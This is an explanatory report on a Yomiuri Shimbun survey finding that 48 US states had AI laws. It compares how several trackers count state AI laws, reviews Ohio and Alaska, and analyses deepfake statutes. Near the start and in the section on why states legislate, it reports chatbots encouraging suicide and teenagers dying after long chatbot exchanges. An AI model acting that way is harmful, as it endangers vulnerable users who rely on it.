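# The Yomiuri Shimbun survey of artificial intelligence laws in the US states

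## What the newspaper counted and reported

On 17 January 2026 the *Yomiuri Shimbun*, a Japanese daily newspaper, reported that 48 of the 50 US states had enacted laws regulating artificial intelligence (AI). At least 13 states set penalties for breaking such laws, and 30 had enacted new ones since Donald Trump returned to the presidency on 20 January 2025. The newspaper got these figures by reviewing state laws and adding data from a US campaign group.

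Many of the laws the Yomiuri counted concern generative AI, software that produces text, pictures, video or sound on request. Many deal with deepfakes, which are images, videos or recordings that AI has made or altered so that they falsely appear to show a real person. Others deal with chatbots, programs that converse with users. The Yomiuri attributed the growth in state laws to disinformation and to cases in which chatbots had encouraged suicide.

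Searches in English, Japanese, Korean and Chinese did not find the original article. The findings here come from *US State Laws Regulate AI, Criminalize Fake Images and Doctor Impersonation*, a post by the Korean blogger kimjc00. It retells the article in rough machine English and uses it to attack the South Korean government for being lenient with AI companies, so its account needs checking before anyone relies on it.

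The post's dates contain a consistent error. It puts Trump's inauguration on "January 25, 2020", a federal executive order on "December 25th" and Japan's AI law on "May 25th". Koreans write the year first, often with two digits, so the translation software almost certainly rendered the year 2025 as the 25th day of the month. Sidley's *Unpacking the December 11, 2025 Executive Order* (2025) gives the order's actual date in its title, and Kyodo News' *Japan's 1st law to promote safe AI use, development enacted* (2025) puts the final vote on the Japanese law on 28 May 2025. With the dates corrected, the figure of 30 states covers about one year of law-making, not six.

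### The rest of the findings

| What the newspaper counted | Number of states |
|---|---|
| Any law regulating AI | 48 (all but Ohio and Alaska) |
| A new law since 20 January 2025 | 30 |
| Penalties for breaking an AI law | at least 13 |
| Rules on the use of AI by public bodies | 13 |
| A ban on AI posing as a doctor | 10 |
| Rules for chatbots | 6 |

The number 13 appears twice by coincidence, and nothing in the post suggests that it refers to the same states both times. If 30 of the 48 states enacted new laws after January 2025, the other 18 are on the list only because of older laws.

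Other lists match the newspaper's finding on Alaska. WashU Law, the law school of Washington University in St. Louis, has no entry for the state, and the law firm BCLP lists a proposed bill there, SB 33 of January 2025. Ohio is covered in the comparison with other counts.

The Yomiuri illustrated its numbers with four states. Arkansas made it a crime to create and distribute obscene deepfakes. WashU Law lists HB 1877, which is likely part of this and which amended the state's laws on child sexual abuse images from 21 July 2025. Montana banned deepfakes in election material during the 60 days before a vote. California required chatbot companies to respond appropriately when a user mentions suicide, which lawyers call a crisis protocol. In New Mexico, a consumer protection bill stalled in 2025 after AI companies opposed it. This was most likely HB 60, the New Mexico Artificial Intelligence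 Act.

kimjc00 writes that six states "plan to regulate" chatbots, which could mean that they had passed laws or only intended to. Passed laws are the better reading, because six is close to the number in other sources. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Enacted AI Legislation* (2026), a chart from a privacy think tank, lists chatbot laws in five states: California, Maine, New Hampshire, New York and Utah. A count of plans would probably have been higher, since Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026), a law firm's monthly bulletin, counted at least 19 new chatbot bills across the country at the start of 2026.

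### The campaign group's data and the limits of a count

The newspaper used data from the Transparency Coalition, a non-profit in Seattle. In a press release of 30 October 2025, the group says its purpose is to protect children, consumers and democracy from the harms of AI (Transparency Coalition, 2025). Its tax status as a charity restricts its lobbying. A sister organisation, the Transparency Coalition Action Fund, works with lawmakers of both parties to support bills.

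By late October 2025 the group had tracked nearly 600 AI bills from that year and found that 73 of them, in 27 states, had become law. The newspaper's figure of 30 states is slightly higher. Laws signed in the following weeks, or laws the newspaper found itself, could explain the difference. The newspaper's total of 48 states cannot come from one year's laws, so the Yomiuri must also have counted older statutes. Nazareno and Douglas-Glenn, in *Six Years of Proposed AI Legislation Across the US States*, counted 142 state AI bills that passed between 2019 and 2024.

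That the data came from campaigners matters little for whether a law exists, since anybody can look it up by its bill number. Deciding what counts as "regulating AI" takes more judgement. The Transparency Coalition's own list for 2025 includes an Arkansas law on who owns the output of an AI system, an Illinois requirement that community colleges use human instructors, and bans in Kansas and Oregon on running foreign systems such as the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek on state computers. A stricter compiler might have left some of these out. The blog post gives no definition that the Yomiuri applied.

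The survey is good evidence that 48 state legislatures have passed laws involving AI, which means such laws are not confined to a few states or one party. However, it counts each state once, even though the states' laws differ enormously. Alabama is counted for measures such as the two from 2024 in Orrick's *U.S. AI Law Tracker*. One widened the definition of child sexual abuse material to cover computer-made images indistinguishable from real ones, and the other restricted deceptive AI media in elections. California is also counted once, though it has at least eight statutes on the Future of Privacy Forum's chart, on matters from chatbots to the safety of the most powerful models.

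The total therefore doesn't show how much each law covers. The Salina Post (2025), a Kansas news site, reported in December that only four states (Colorado, California, Utah and Texas) had passed laws setting some rules for AI across the private sector. The Institute for Family Studies, a think tank, reviewed 276 enacted state laws that touch on AI and found that they ranged from budget items to bans on child abuse images. Reading statutes also can't show whether a prosecutor has ever used a law, whether a judge would uphold it, or whether there are fewer deepfakes because of it; answering those questions requires court records and studies of behaviour.

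### From bill to law in force

A state law begins as a bill, a draft that a legislator introduces. A committee usually hears witnesses and may rewrite the text. Both chambers must then pass the same version, except in Nebraska, which has only one chamber. The governor can sign or veto the bill, and legislators can override a veto with enough votes. In most states a bill also becomes law if the governor leaves it unsigned for a set number of days.

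Most AI bills never become law. *How Deepfake Regulation Dominated State AI Policy in 2025*, by MultiState, a firm that follows state legislation for its clients, counted 1,208 AI bills in 2025, of which 144, or about one in eight, became law. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* includes a 2026 chatbot bill that Arizona's governor vetoed and another from Hawaii that was still waiting for a signature. News reports sometimes count bills and laws together, which makes it seem that the states have passed far more laws than they have. The Yomiuri's figures are for enacted laws.

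An enacted law is not in force until the date its duties begin. Legislatures usually set that date later than enactment to give companies time to prepare and officials time to write detailed rules. JETRO, Japan's trade promotion body, lists both dates for four state laws. The table adds New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, using dates from Orrick and WashU Law.

| Law | Enacted | Takes effect | On 17 January 2026 |
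|---|---|---|---|
| Utah SB 226 (telling consumers that they are dealing with AI) | 27 March 2025 | 7 May 2025 | in force |
| Texas HB 149 (AI governance) | 22 June 2025 | 1 January 2026 | in force for 16 days |
| California SB 53 (safety disclosure by makers of frontier models) | 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | in force for 16 days |
| Colorado SB 25B-004 (high-risk AI) | 28 August 2025 | 30 June 2026 | not in force |
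| New York RAISE Act (frontier models) | 19 December 2025 | 1 January 2027 | not in force |

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems, and each law has its own definition of them. The Colorado entry is an August 2025 act that delayed the start of the state's 2024 AI law until the summer of 2026.

New York governors often sign a bill on the understanding that the legislature will amend it in the next session. Orrick's January 2026 bulletin described the RAISE Act with changes that legislators were widely expected to pass but had not yet passed. On the day of the Yomiuri's report, New York had enacted a law on frontier models, but its wording was not final and its duties would not take effect for almost a year.

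If the newspaper had counted only laws in force, the total of 48 would probably have changed little, because most states have several AI laws and some of them are old. Alabama's two have applied since October 2024. The narrower counts would have been more likely to change. New York's chatbot law took effect on 5 November 2025 and California's in January 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws* (2025), so a reader of the survey could easily have credited California with a duty that had applied to companies for only about two weeks. Later chatbot laws have longer delays. Another list from WashU Law says they start on 1 January 2027 in Oregon and Washington, and on 1 July 2027 in Idaho and Nebraska.

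### Civil law, criminal law and the 13 states with penalties

American states enforce their laws through criminal and civil cases. In a criminal case, a prosecutor charges a person or company and must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. A conviction can bring prison, a fine and a criminal record. In a civil case, somebody sues and usually needs to show only that the claim is more likely true than not. The court can then order the losing side to pay money or stop what it is doing. A civil penalty is money that a person or company pays to the state for breaking a law, without any conviction.

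The attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, whom voters elect in most states, brings many of the civil cases against companies. Every state has a general law against deceptive business practices, and an attorney general can use it against an AI company even if the legislature has never passed a law on AI. Residents of Ohio and Alaska therefore have some protection. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for State AI Regulation* (2025) predicted that attorneys general would concentrate on AI issues involving consumer protection and privacy.

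Some laws also contain a private right of action, which lets injured people sue for themselves. According to Morrison Foerster, California's chatbot law has one and New York's does not. *2025 State AI Laws Expand Liability, Raise Insurance Risks* (Ryan, Vance and Boley, 2025) identifies another in New Hampshire. A single law can combine different kinds of enforcement, such as an Alabama law described by BCLP that carries criminal penalties and also allows the attorney general, among others, to seek a court order stopping the conduct.

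According to kimjc00, the survey found that at least 13 states have enacted "criminal penalties for developers who violate the laws". If a developer is an organisation that builds an AI system, this is hard to reconcile with the statutes. MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) found that 110 of the 136 state AI laws enacted by November of that year put no duty on private developers or on deployers, the organisations that use AI in their business. Most of the laws punish a particular use of AI, such as making a sexual deepfake, and the defendant is the person who made or shared the picture, as in the Yomiuri's own Arkansas example. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act do put duties on developers, but their penalties are civil.

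The word "criminal" may have been added in translation. Japanese newspapers usually call the penalty clauses of a statute *bassoku*, a term that covers both criminal punishment and administrative fines. The headline of kimjc00's Korean version uses *hyeongsa cheobeol*, which means criminal punishment only. The point cannot be settled without the Yomiuri's own text, so the safer reading is that at least 13 states have some kind of penalty for breaking an AI law.

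Even on that reading the number looks low. MultiState counted 67 new laws restricting deepfakes in 2025 alone, and legislatures seldom forbid something without attaching a consequence. The newspaper may have counted only penalties that could apply to companies, or only those it had confirmed, and the phrase "at least" is consistent with either.

### Why the states legislate

Under the US Constitution, states have a general power to make laws on crime, health, safety and business within their borders. Federal law overrides state law where the two conflict, which lawyers call preemption. If Congress has passed no law on a subject, states are usually free to pass their own.

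Congress has passed little on AI. The only federal statute on the Future of Privacy Forum's chart is the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, which deals with intimate images published without consent, including deepfakes. Jenner & Block describes the rest of that year's federal activity as mostly deregulation, along with efforts to restrain the states. A provision the House of Representatives put into a budget bill would have stopped states from enacting or enforcing laws on AI models, but it met opposition from both parties, and a softer Senate version also failed. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal them.

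State lawmakers were also hearing the complaints. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation* (2026) described a growing number of lawsuits over teenagers who had died by suicide, or suffered severe distress, after long exchanges with Character.AI chatbots and ChatGPT. Chatlani reported in *AI therapy chatbots draw new oversight as suicides raise alarm* that states were passing laws to stop chatbots from giving young users mental health advice, and spoke to people who had met the bereaved families. Republicans and Democrats can both support child safety measures, and the federal government has been reluctant to oppose them. David Sacks, who was then leading Trump's AI policy, said in December 2025 that the administration would not fight state measures on "kid safety".

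Japan's law of May 2025, by contrast, lets the government investigate the misuse of AI and warn the public about it, but Kyodo News noted that it contains no penalties. After the survey appeared, US states under both parties kept passing AI laws despite opposition from Washington, Fortune (2026) reported in June. The Yomiuri's figure of six was out of date within months. Partway through 2026, MultiState counted twelve states that had enacted rules that year for companion chatbots, which keep up a personal, human-like relationship with their users.

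## How other counts compare with the 48 states

The Yomiuri's count of 48 includes states with an AI law from any year, while its count of 30 includes only those that passed one from 20 January 2025 onwards. A state that restricted election deepfakes in 2023 and has passed no AI law since would be among the 48 but not the 30.

Institutes, associations, law firms and campaign groups keep lists of state AI bills and laws, known as trackers. Most trackers publish yearly totals, which are easier to compare with the survey's 30 than with its running total of 48. Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, reported that 46 states enacted AI laws in 2025 alone. The count comes from New York University's Center on Technology Policy, which Brennen directs. Unless laws have been repealed, at least 46 states therefore have an AI law, and two more states with older laws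 would bring the total to 48.

*US States Move Forward With AI Laws*, an article from the online education company DeepLearning.AI, repeats a lower figure from the *New York Times* of more than 100 existing laws in 40 states. That is too small to be a total for all years, because MultiState counted 99 new laws in 2024 and 144 in 2025. It is probably a single-year count that others repeated without the year.

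### The counts for 2025

Five organisations counted the state AI laws of 2025, and the highest total is almost eight times the lowest. The National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), which serves lawmakers and their staff, counted about 100 measures in 38 states. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025), which covers bills that affect companies, gives the lowest total.

| Who counted | Total for 2025 | States | What the total includes |
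|---|---|---|---|
| NYU | 159 laws | 46 | AI laws, with 37 data centre laws counted separately |
| MultiState | 136 laws by 21 November, 144 by year end | no state total | anything related to AI, broadly defined |
| NCSL | about 100 measures | 38 | "measures", a wider word than laws |
| Transparency Coalition | 73 laws by late October | 27 | laws the group considers AI-related |
| Future of Privacy Forum | 20 laws out of 210 bills | no state total | bills that bear on companies |

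MultiState explains most fully how it decides what to count. The firm tracks bills for hundreds of clients with different interests, and its AI list combines all of those interests. The list therefore includes laws on generative AI, AI study committees, and funding for AI investment or education. It also includes laws on self-driving cars, facial recognition, the "right to compute" (which limit how far a state may restrict private computing) and regulatory sandboxes (which let companies test products under relaxed rules).

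Some of MultiState's counting choices are unrelated to AI. New York often uses two matching bills to make one law, and MultiState counts the pair once among enacted laws but twice among bills. It also includes two Virginia laws signed in 2024 in its 2025 total because they belong to a legislative session that spanned both years.

NYU's total was higher than MultiState's even though it excluded laws on data centres, the buildings that house the computers that run AI. NYU's figure for 2025 would have been 196 if it had included them.

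The Transparency Coalition's total is harder to explain. In posts, the Transparency Coalition (2025) described its 30-page annual report as a guide to "every new AI-related law enacted this year", yet it found only about half as many laws as MultiState. The earlier cut-off date can't account for much of that gap, since Brennen reports that NYU had counted 121 laws in 39 states by 1 July 2025, nearly four months before the Transparency Coalition published its report. The group must have defined AI-related laws more narrowly than its posts suggest. That would suit a group concerned with protecting children and consumers, which has little reason to list a law allowing tests of self-driving cars.

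NCSL's count of "measures" may include some resolutions as well as laws. A resolution can express an opinion or set up a committee without binding the public.

### Which trackers include which laws

Four laws from 2025 help show how the counts differ. Each could put its state on a list of states with AI laws.

Mississippi's SB 2426, which concerns a task force to study AI, places no duty on companies or the public. MultiState still counts it and cites it as an example of a law with no mandates. WashU Law would probably count it too, because its table includes the Delaware act that created an AI commission. Orrick describes its tracker as a summary of key AI laws that may affect a business, and a task force like this has no such effect.

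The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade association for technology companies, also treats study committees as a separate category in its *2025 State Landscape* (2025). It praises task forces for helping legislators understand the technology before they regulate it. In the same document, CCIA opposes a California bill that it says would effectively ban any chatbot children might be able to use. Its support for committees fits with its opposition to stricter rules.

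Ohio's state budget, HB 96, created a grant programme for AI in community colleges, according to Recording Law's *Ohio AI Laws and Regulation (2026)* (2026), a page on a legal reference website. The programme offers five $100,000 grants a year for courses, staff training, student certificates and equipment. MultiState's rule explicitly covers budget items that promote education on AI. The Institute for Family Studies' *Patchwork or Consensus* would also include the programme, since it covers laws from 2023 to 2025 that "address AI in some manner", but a law firm advising companies has little reason to mention it.

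Arkansas's HB 1877 amended the state's laws on child sexual abuse images. Such amendments may not use the words "artificial intelligence". According to Orrick, the similar Alabama law covers pictures made by "digital, computer generated, or other means", so a compiler who searched only for "AI" could miss it. Orrick's tracker is for businesses, but it lists the Alabama law. The Future of Privacy Forum's 20 laws probably include few like these, because the defendant is usually an individual.

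California's SB 243, the state's law on companion chatbots, puts duties directly on companies. Every general tracker would include it.

| Tracker | Study committee | Budget item | Amended child abuse image law | Chatbot duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiState | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Institute for Family Studies | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| NYU | probably | probably | probably | yes |
| WashU Law | probably | probably not | yes | yes |
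| Transparency Coalition | probably not | probably not | probably | yes |
| Orrick | no | no | yes | yes |
| Future of Privacy Forum's 20 laws | probably not | probably not | probably not | yes |

The entries marked "probably" are inferences from each organisation's description of its work and the size of its total. The entry for the Future of Privacy Forum is the least certain. The organisation does follow bills on task forces and investment, which make up 7.5% and 5.9% of the state AI bills in its chart, but a law creating a committee of legislators still seems unlikely to count as one that affects companies.

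MultiState would count a state whose only AI law in 2025 resembled Mississippi's, but Orrick's tracker would omit it. Across many states, such differences in which laws are included can produce totals as far apart as 27 and 46, even if no one misreads a statute. WashU Law's list is broad in another way, since it includes Delaware's general law on personal data, which a compiler interested only in AI might well leave out.

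### Where the figure of 30 probably came from

The Yomiuri's count of 30 states is close to the Transparency Coalition's 27 and well below NCSL's 38 and NYU's 46. Since the newspaper used the Coalition's data, it probably started from those 27 states and added three, but kimjc00 does not explain how the newspaper reached its total.

The other three could have come from late signings, because MultiState reported that seven states were still in session on 21 November. But MultiState's total grew by only eight laws between then and the end of the year, and late signings would account for the three only if they came from states with nothing on the group's list. If the newspaper instead found the three in its own review of statutes, that review probably wasn't both complete and based on a broad rule, because such a review would have turned up many more laws.

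The 30 is therefore probably too low as a count of all the states that passed some kind of AI law in that period. It also seems to be based on a narrower rule than the 48, so subtracting one from the other is risky. Doing so gives 18 states with only older laws, but the number is two if NYU's 46 states are all among the Yomiuri's 48.

### Ohio

*US States Move Forward With AI Laws* appears to contradict the Yomiuri's finding that Ohio had no AI law. According to the article, an Ohio law that took effect in late March 2026 bans using AI to copy a person's voice or likeness, without permission, to sell a product or make intimate images. If the governor signed that law before 17 January, the Yomiuri either missed it or counted only laws in force.

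The Ohio law almost certainly does not exist. *AI deepfake policy in Ohio* (2026), by Ballotpedia, a non-profit encyclopedia of American politics, says that as of 23 March 2026 the state had enacted no law on deepfakes in political messages or on sexual deepfakes. That leaves a few days uncovered, but Ballotpedia's *Forty-eight States Now Have Laws Addressing Sexually Explicit Deepfakes* (2026), published on 5 August, lists Ohio as one of the two states still without a law on sexually explicit deepfakes.

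A list of bills signed in December 2025 also supports Ballotpedia's finding. An ordinary Ohio law takes effect 90 days after the governor's office files it with the secretary of state, so a law that took effect in late March would normally have been signed in the second half of December. Governor Mike DeWine signed a batch of bills on 19 December 2025. His office's press release, *Governor DeWine Signs Bills Into Law* (2025), lists 18 of them, on subjects that include property tax, imitation meat and dangerous dogs. None concerns AI or the use of a person's likeness. The release covers only one day, so it does not prove the finding.

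The article may have mistaken a bill for a law. Its description closely matches Ohio's HB 185, which would change the rules on using someone's "persona" without permission and ban certain deepfake recordings (Ohio Legislature, *Regards an individual's persona usage; prohibit certain deepfakes*). The bill was in a House committee in May 2025, and Recording Law still listed it as pending in March 2026.

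Another bill, SB 163, has advanced further. The Ohio Legislature's *Regards AI images, simulated child porn, replica identity fraud* shows that it passed the Senate and went to a House committee, where it remained in June 2026. The bill would require watermarks on AI-generated products, ban simulated child sexual abuse images and make it identity fraud to misuse a replica of a person.

Ohio nevertheless had an AI law when the Yomiuri published its survey. Besides the college grants, HB 96 requires every public school district to adopt a policy on AI, according to Recording Law. DeWine signed the bill on 30 June 2025. The state education department had to publish a model policy by the end of 2025, and schools had until 1 July 2026 to adopt it or write their own. Recording Law is a secondary source that cites the education department for these details.

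Whether this makes Ohio a state that "regulates AI" depends on the definition. The law requires schools to have a policy but doesn't require or forbid the use of AI. However, the Transparency Coalition's list includes an Illinois law on who may teach at community colleges, and the Yomiuri counted rules for public bodies in other states. By those standards, the Yomiuri should have included Ohio, for a total of 49 states in January 2026. The newspaper may have overlooked Ohio because the provision on schools is a short part of a state budget.

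### Alaska

The newspaper's finding on Alaska is better supported. None of these sources records an AI law in the state as of January 2026, and the state had not set up a study committee by then. A resolution to create one had been waiting in the House Finance Committee since 11 April 2025, according to the Alaska Legislature's *Establishing the Joint Legislative Task Force on Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

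Alaska's existing law on child sexual abuse images did not adequately address AI-generated ones because prosecutors had "to prove the harm of an actual child", as Sarah Vance, a Republican state representative, put it. Vance sponsored HB 47 to change this. The Alaska House passed the bill unanimously on 27 February 2026, after adding strict limits on children's use of social media (KTOO, *Alaska House passes bill limiting AI sexual imagery and child social media*, 2026).

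The ban on AI-generated images became law through a different bill, HB 239, which began as a measure on drivers who flee fatal accidents. Over several weeks in the spring, senators added more than a dozen proposals to it, including SB 247, which made it a crime to create AI-generated sexual images of anyone under 18. Smith (2026) reported in *Alaska Legislature approves wide-ranging crime bill package* that the Senate passed the package unanimously on 19 May and that the House accepted it the next day by 39 votes to 1. Some members of the House minority objected that the individual proposals needed more public discussion.

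The bill became law without Governor Mike Dunleavy's signature, according to Marijuana Moment's *Alaska Bill To Let People Seal Their Marijuana Convictions Becomes Law*. BillTrack50 (2026), a service that tracks legislation, gives the date as 18 June. *Sweeping Changes to Alaska's Criminal Laws* (Campion, 2026) gives its effective date as 1 July. Campion, a lawyer writing for school boards, calls the rise in the age of consent from 16 to 18 the law's most important change and doesn't discuss AI.

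With Alaska added, the newspaper's own list would now stand at 49 states. Counting Ohio's school provision as well, it would be all 50.

Ballotpedia's August count is also 48 states, but it covers only laws on sexually explicit deepfakes, which Ohio and New Mexico lack. In March 2026 Ballotpedia had counted 46 states with such laws. That month Recording Law listed Ohio, Alaska and Missouri as the states with no deepfake law of any kind, so Alaska and Missouri seem to be the two added by August. Missouri was already on the Yomiuri's list in January, so the newspaper must have counted some other kind of AI law there.

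### What the laws are about

MultiState sorted the 2025 laws in its count by what they require and whom they apply to. It published the breakdown in November and updated it in *2025 State of State AI Policy*.

| Kind of law | By 21 November 2025 | By the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Restricts deepfakes | 65 | 67 |
| Puts duties only on public bodies | 19 | 22 |
| Contains no duties | 26 | 27 |
| Puts duties on private developers or deployers | 26 | 28 |
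| Total | 136 | 144 |

In the November column, 81% of the laws fall in the first three rows and place no requirements on private developers or deployers. By the end of the year, the number of these laws had risen from 110 to 116, but their share was still 81%.

The table's boundary between the deepfake laws and the last row is inexact. A Texas law, SB 441, gives apps and websites 72 hours to remove a sexual deepfake after a reasonable request. That is a duty on private companies, but MultiState discusses the law with the deepfake laws and leaves it off its list of private-sector mandates. The true number of laws that require something of companies is therefore a little higher than 28.

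Even the laws in the last row are mostly narrow. Of the 26 that MultiState found by November, 15 apply to deployers in particular fields. Five of those concern health care, such as a Maryland law that stops insurers and their reviewers from letting software replace a clinician's judgement. A California law requires food delivery apps to let customers reach a human being. A Nevada law stops electricity and water companies from letting AI decide whether to cut off service in a disaster. MultiState classed only five of the 26 as broad, including California's SB 53, on frontier models, and AB 316, which prevents a defendant from arguing in court that the AI caused the harm on its own.

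This breakdown explains much of the difference between the trackers' counts. Of MultiState's 136 laws, 26 put duties on private developers and deployers, which is close to the Future of Privacy Forum's total of 20. The two organisations roughly agree on how much the states demanded of companies in 2025, but differ on which other laws to count.

A separate count supports the large share of deepfake laws. Ballotpedia's *State of Deepfake Legislation 2025 Mid-Year Report* (2025) found 64 deepfake laws by 10 July 2025, compared with 52 by the same date in 2024. Of the 64, 42 dealt with sexually explicit deepfakes and eight with political messages. Ballotpedia's July count was nearly as high as MultiState's in November, so Ballotpedia's definition must be somewhat wider. The report also found that the number of states with laws on sexual deepfakes rose from 32 to 45 in about six months. Passing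 a deepfake law may have been the easiest way for those 13 states to be counted as regulating AI.

### Rules for public bodies

The Yomiuri counted 13 states with rules on how public bodies use AI, and kimjc00 gives document writing as an example. California's SB 524 fits that description because it requires police forces to disclose whether they used AI to write all or part of a report.

Thirteen is probably too low. MultiState found 22 laws in 2025 alone that put duties only on the public sector. Even if all 22 came from just 13 states, a running total should also include states that acted earlier. Some laws put duties on both the public and private sectors. Many requirements in the final version of Texas's HB 149 apply only to public bodies because legislators removed the equivalent duties on companies, but the law keeps some disclosure rules for private deployers.

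Legislators often propose rules on government use of AI, which was the largest category in the Future of Privacy Forum's chart, with 14.6% of state AI bills. A legislature can control what its own agencies do without regulating an industry, and companies that don't sell to the state have less reason to object.

Reviewing statutes also misses the rules that governors and agencies make without the legislature. Ohio's administrative department has a policy, IT-17, that sets privacy and planning requirements for AI in state government and created a council to oversee its use, according to Recording Law. *US States Move Forward With AI Laws* reports that California Governor Gavin Newsom issued an executive order on 30 March 2026 requiring the state's AI tools to protect privacy, support civil rights and reduce bias.

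MultiState keeps a separate count of "major actions" on AI, which include laws, regulations and executive orders. By the end of 2025 it had recorded 271 over several years. California had taken 38 of them, Texas 16, Illinois and New York 15 each, and Utah 14. Those five states account for more than a third of the total.

### The count in 2026

By 1 July 2026, NYU had counted 109 AI laws passed that year in 29 states, down from 121 in 39 states by the same date in 2025. Another 28 laws dealt with data centres, one more than the year before.

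Ten of the 21 states without a new AI law were still in session, including California, which Brennen said was widely expected to pass one. If all ten passed one, the total would reach 39. Matching the 2025 total of 46 would also require governors to sign bills left over from finished sessions, or legislatures to return for special sessions.

The subjects of the laws also changed. Companion chatbots became the most active area, with 14 new laws by July. At least six laws restricted health insurers' use of AI, including in Iowa and Washington. Connecticut and Nebraska limited dynamic pricing, in which software adjusts what customers pay. Legislatures almost stopped considering broad rules against discrimination by algorithms, and Colorado greatly narrowed the law it had passed in 2024.

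NYU's centre publishes its full-year count each December. In early December 2026, the latest full-year totals were still those for 2025. NYU's centre counted 159 laws in 46 states that year, and MultiState counted 144 laws.

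## What the laws say about deepfakes

By 30 July 2026, every state except Ohio had passed a law on deepfakes, according to Ballotpedia's *49 states have passed at least one deepfake law since 2019* (Ryan, 2026). Ohio and New Mexico are the only states without a law on sexual deepfakes, but New Mexico has had one on election deepfakes since 2024. Of all the states' deepfake laws, 87% date from 2024 or later. According to MultiState's *Deepfake Legislation in 2025 Dominates State AI Bills Signed into Law*, legislators introduced 301 deepfake bills in 2025 and more than a fifth became law, about twice the rate for AI bills in general.

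The laws cover four subjects: AI-made sexual images of children, intimate deepfakes of adults, election deepfakes, and the use of a person's voice or likeness for sale or fraud. Each law sets out the facts, called elements, that a prosecutor or plaintiff must prove. These usually concern what the defendant made or shared, how real it looked, whether the person shown had agreed, and what the defendant knew or intended. A case fails if any element is missing, so the wording shows who could be prosecuted or sued, but not how the law works in practice.

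### Sexual images of children

States have mostly dealt with AI-made child sexual abuse material by widening existing laws, according to WashU Law's *Explicit Images*. For example, Arkansas General Assembly's *House Bill 1877* (2025) amended a 1979 act that already made it a crime to sell, share or possess pictures of a child in sexually explicit conduct. The bill added pictures that are "indistinguishable from the image of a child", meaning that an ordinary person would conclude that they show an actual child engaged in the conduct.

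The rest of the offence is largely unchanged. The prosecutor must prove that the defendant knew what kind of material it was and knowingly sold, shared, possessed or viewed it. Consent is irrelevant, and the prosecutor doesn't have to identify a real child. One of the amended sections had long mentioned computer-generated images, but the image had to depict a child or incorporate a child's picture, so a defendant could argue that an invented child was not a child. Alaska's prosecutors had a similar problem before 2026.

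HB 1877 exempts drawings, cartoons, sculptures and paintings, as well as material that police hold for an investigation. Online services are not liable for what other people post. They may also generate images the law otherwise bans during red teaming, in which testers try to make an AI system produce forbidden output so that the developer can prevent it. Federal law has no equivalent exception, according to the National Association of Attorneys General's *Synthetic Abuse, Real Consequences*, so a company that ran these tests in Arkansas could still commit a federal crime.

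North Dakota reached a similar result by redefining a different word, "minor". North Dakota Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence and Sexual Exploitation* (2026), a memo for a committee of legislators, explains that a 2025 bill widened the definition to include a computer-generated image of a minor. As a result, existing offences that used the word also covered AI images. Arkansas's term "indistinguishable" also appears in the federal definition of child pornography, which Congress rewrote in 2003 after the Supreme Court struck down a broader ban.

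Reports of this material have risen steeply, although official documents give different numbers. According to the North Dakota Legislature, the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which runs the national tip line, received 67,000 AI-related reports in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. The National Association of Attorneys General gives 400,000 for 2025.

Ryan counts 48 states with laws on sexual deepfakes. Of these, 36 cover both children and adults, and the other 12 cover only one of the two groups. The number of states with a law on AI-made images of children is therefore between 36 and 48, and so is the number with a law protecting adults. The two numbers must add up to 84, so if 40 states protected adults, 44 would protect children.

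MultiState had a lower count in January 2026, finding that 28 states had banned the creation of AI-made child sexual abuse material, according to *How Maine is wading into the regulation of explicit AI-generated images* (Davis, 2026). Differences in wording probably explain part of the gap, since a law can ban possessing or sharing an image without mentioning its creation.

### Intimate deepfakes of adults

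The Yomiuri's Arkansas example, a crime of creating and distributing obscene deepfakes, fits another law better than HB 1877. Arkansas General Assembly's *House Bill 1529* (2025), which became law on 17 April 2025, created an offence called "unlawful creation or distribution of deepfake visual material". Legislators wrote this one from scratch. A prosecutor must prove that:

- the defendant knowingly created or distributed the image or video;
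- it shows another person whom viewers could recognise by face, likeness or some other feature;
- it shows that person naked or in a sexual act;
- an ordinary viewer would take it for a real picture of that person;
- the person did not consent.

The prosecutor doesn't have to show that the defendant wanted to hurt or embarrass anybody, or that anyone else saw the picture. So a man who makes a nude deepfake of a colleague and keeps it on his own computer has committed the offence. The act's only exception is for telephone, cable and internet companies that carry other people's content, so satire is not exempt.

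The act also does not use the words "artificial intelligence". It covers any use of technology to depict a person falsely, so a skilled forgery made with ordinary photo-editing software would count.

The Arizona Legislature's *Senate Bill 1462* (2025) added computer-generated pictures to an existing ban on disclosing intimate images. Amending an old offence is quick, and courts and police already know how it works, but its limits also apply to the new images. Arizona's offence is about disclosure, so it doesn't cover someone who makes a picture and shows it to nobody.

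Texas's deepfake offence used to cover only videos made with intent to deceive. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 441*, in force since 1 September 2025, extended it to photographs and other images and removed the requirement of intent to deceive. Consent now counts only if the person shown has signed a plain-language written agreement that describes the deepfake. Threatening to make or share a deepfake in order to coerce, extort, harass or intimidate someone is a separate offence.

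In Texas, labeling the picture as fake is also not a defense. Arkansas's act doesn't mention labels, but it requires that the image look authentic to an ordinary person. A defendant there could argue that an image with the word "fake" printed across it doesn't meet that requirement, though the argument might well fail.

### Websites, apps and nudification tools

Most deepfake laws target the person who makes or shares an image. SB 441 also puts duties on the owners of websites and apps. If the person shown in an intimate deepfake asks for its removal, the owner must remove it within 72 hours and make reasonable efforts to find and remove known identical copies. The site must have an easy way to send such a request and a clear notice explaining it. An earlier version from the Texas Legislature would also have made owners acknowledge each request within 24 hours, but the final law dropped this.

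An owner who misses the deadline is liable to the victim for damages. The attorney general can seek a court order against owners who break the rules repeatedly. Victims may sue under a pseudonym. They have ten years to sue from when they reasonably discover the material or turn 18, whichever is later.

A plaintiff suing the person who made the image must prove that the defendant intended harm, that harm followed, and that the material revealed the victim's identity. A prosecutor does not have to prove any of these, but must meet a higher standard of proof.

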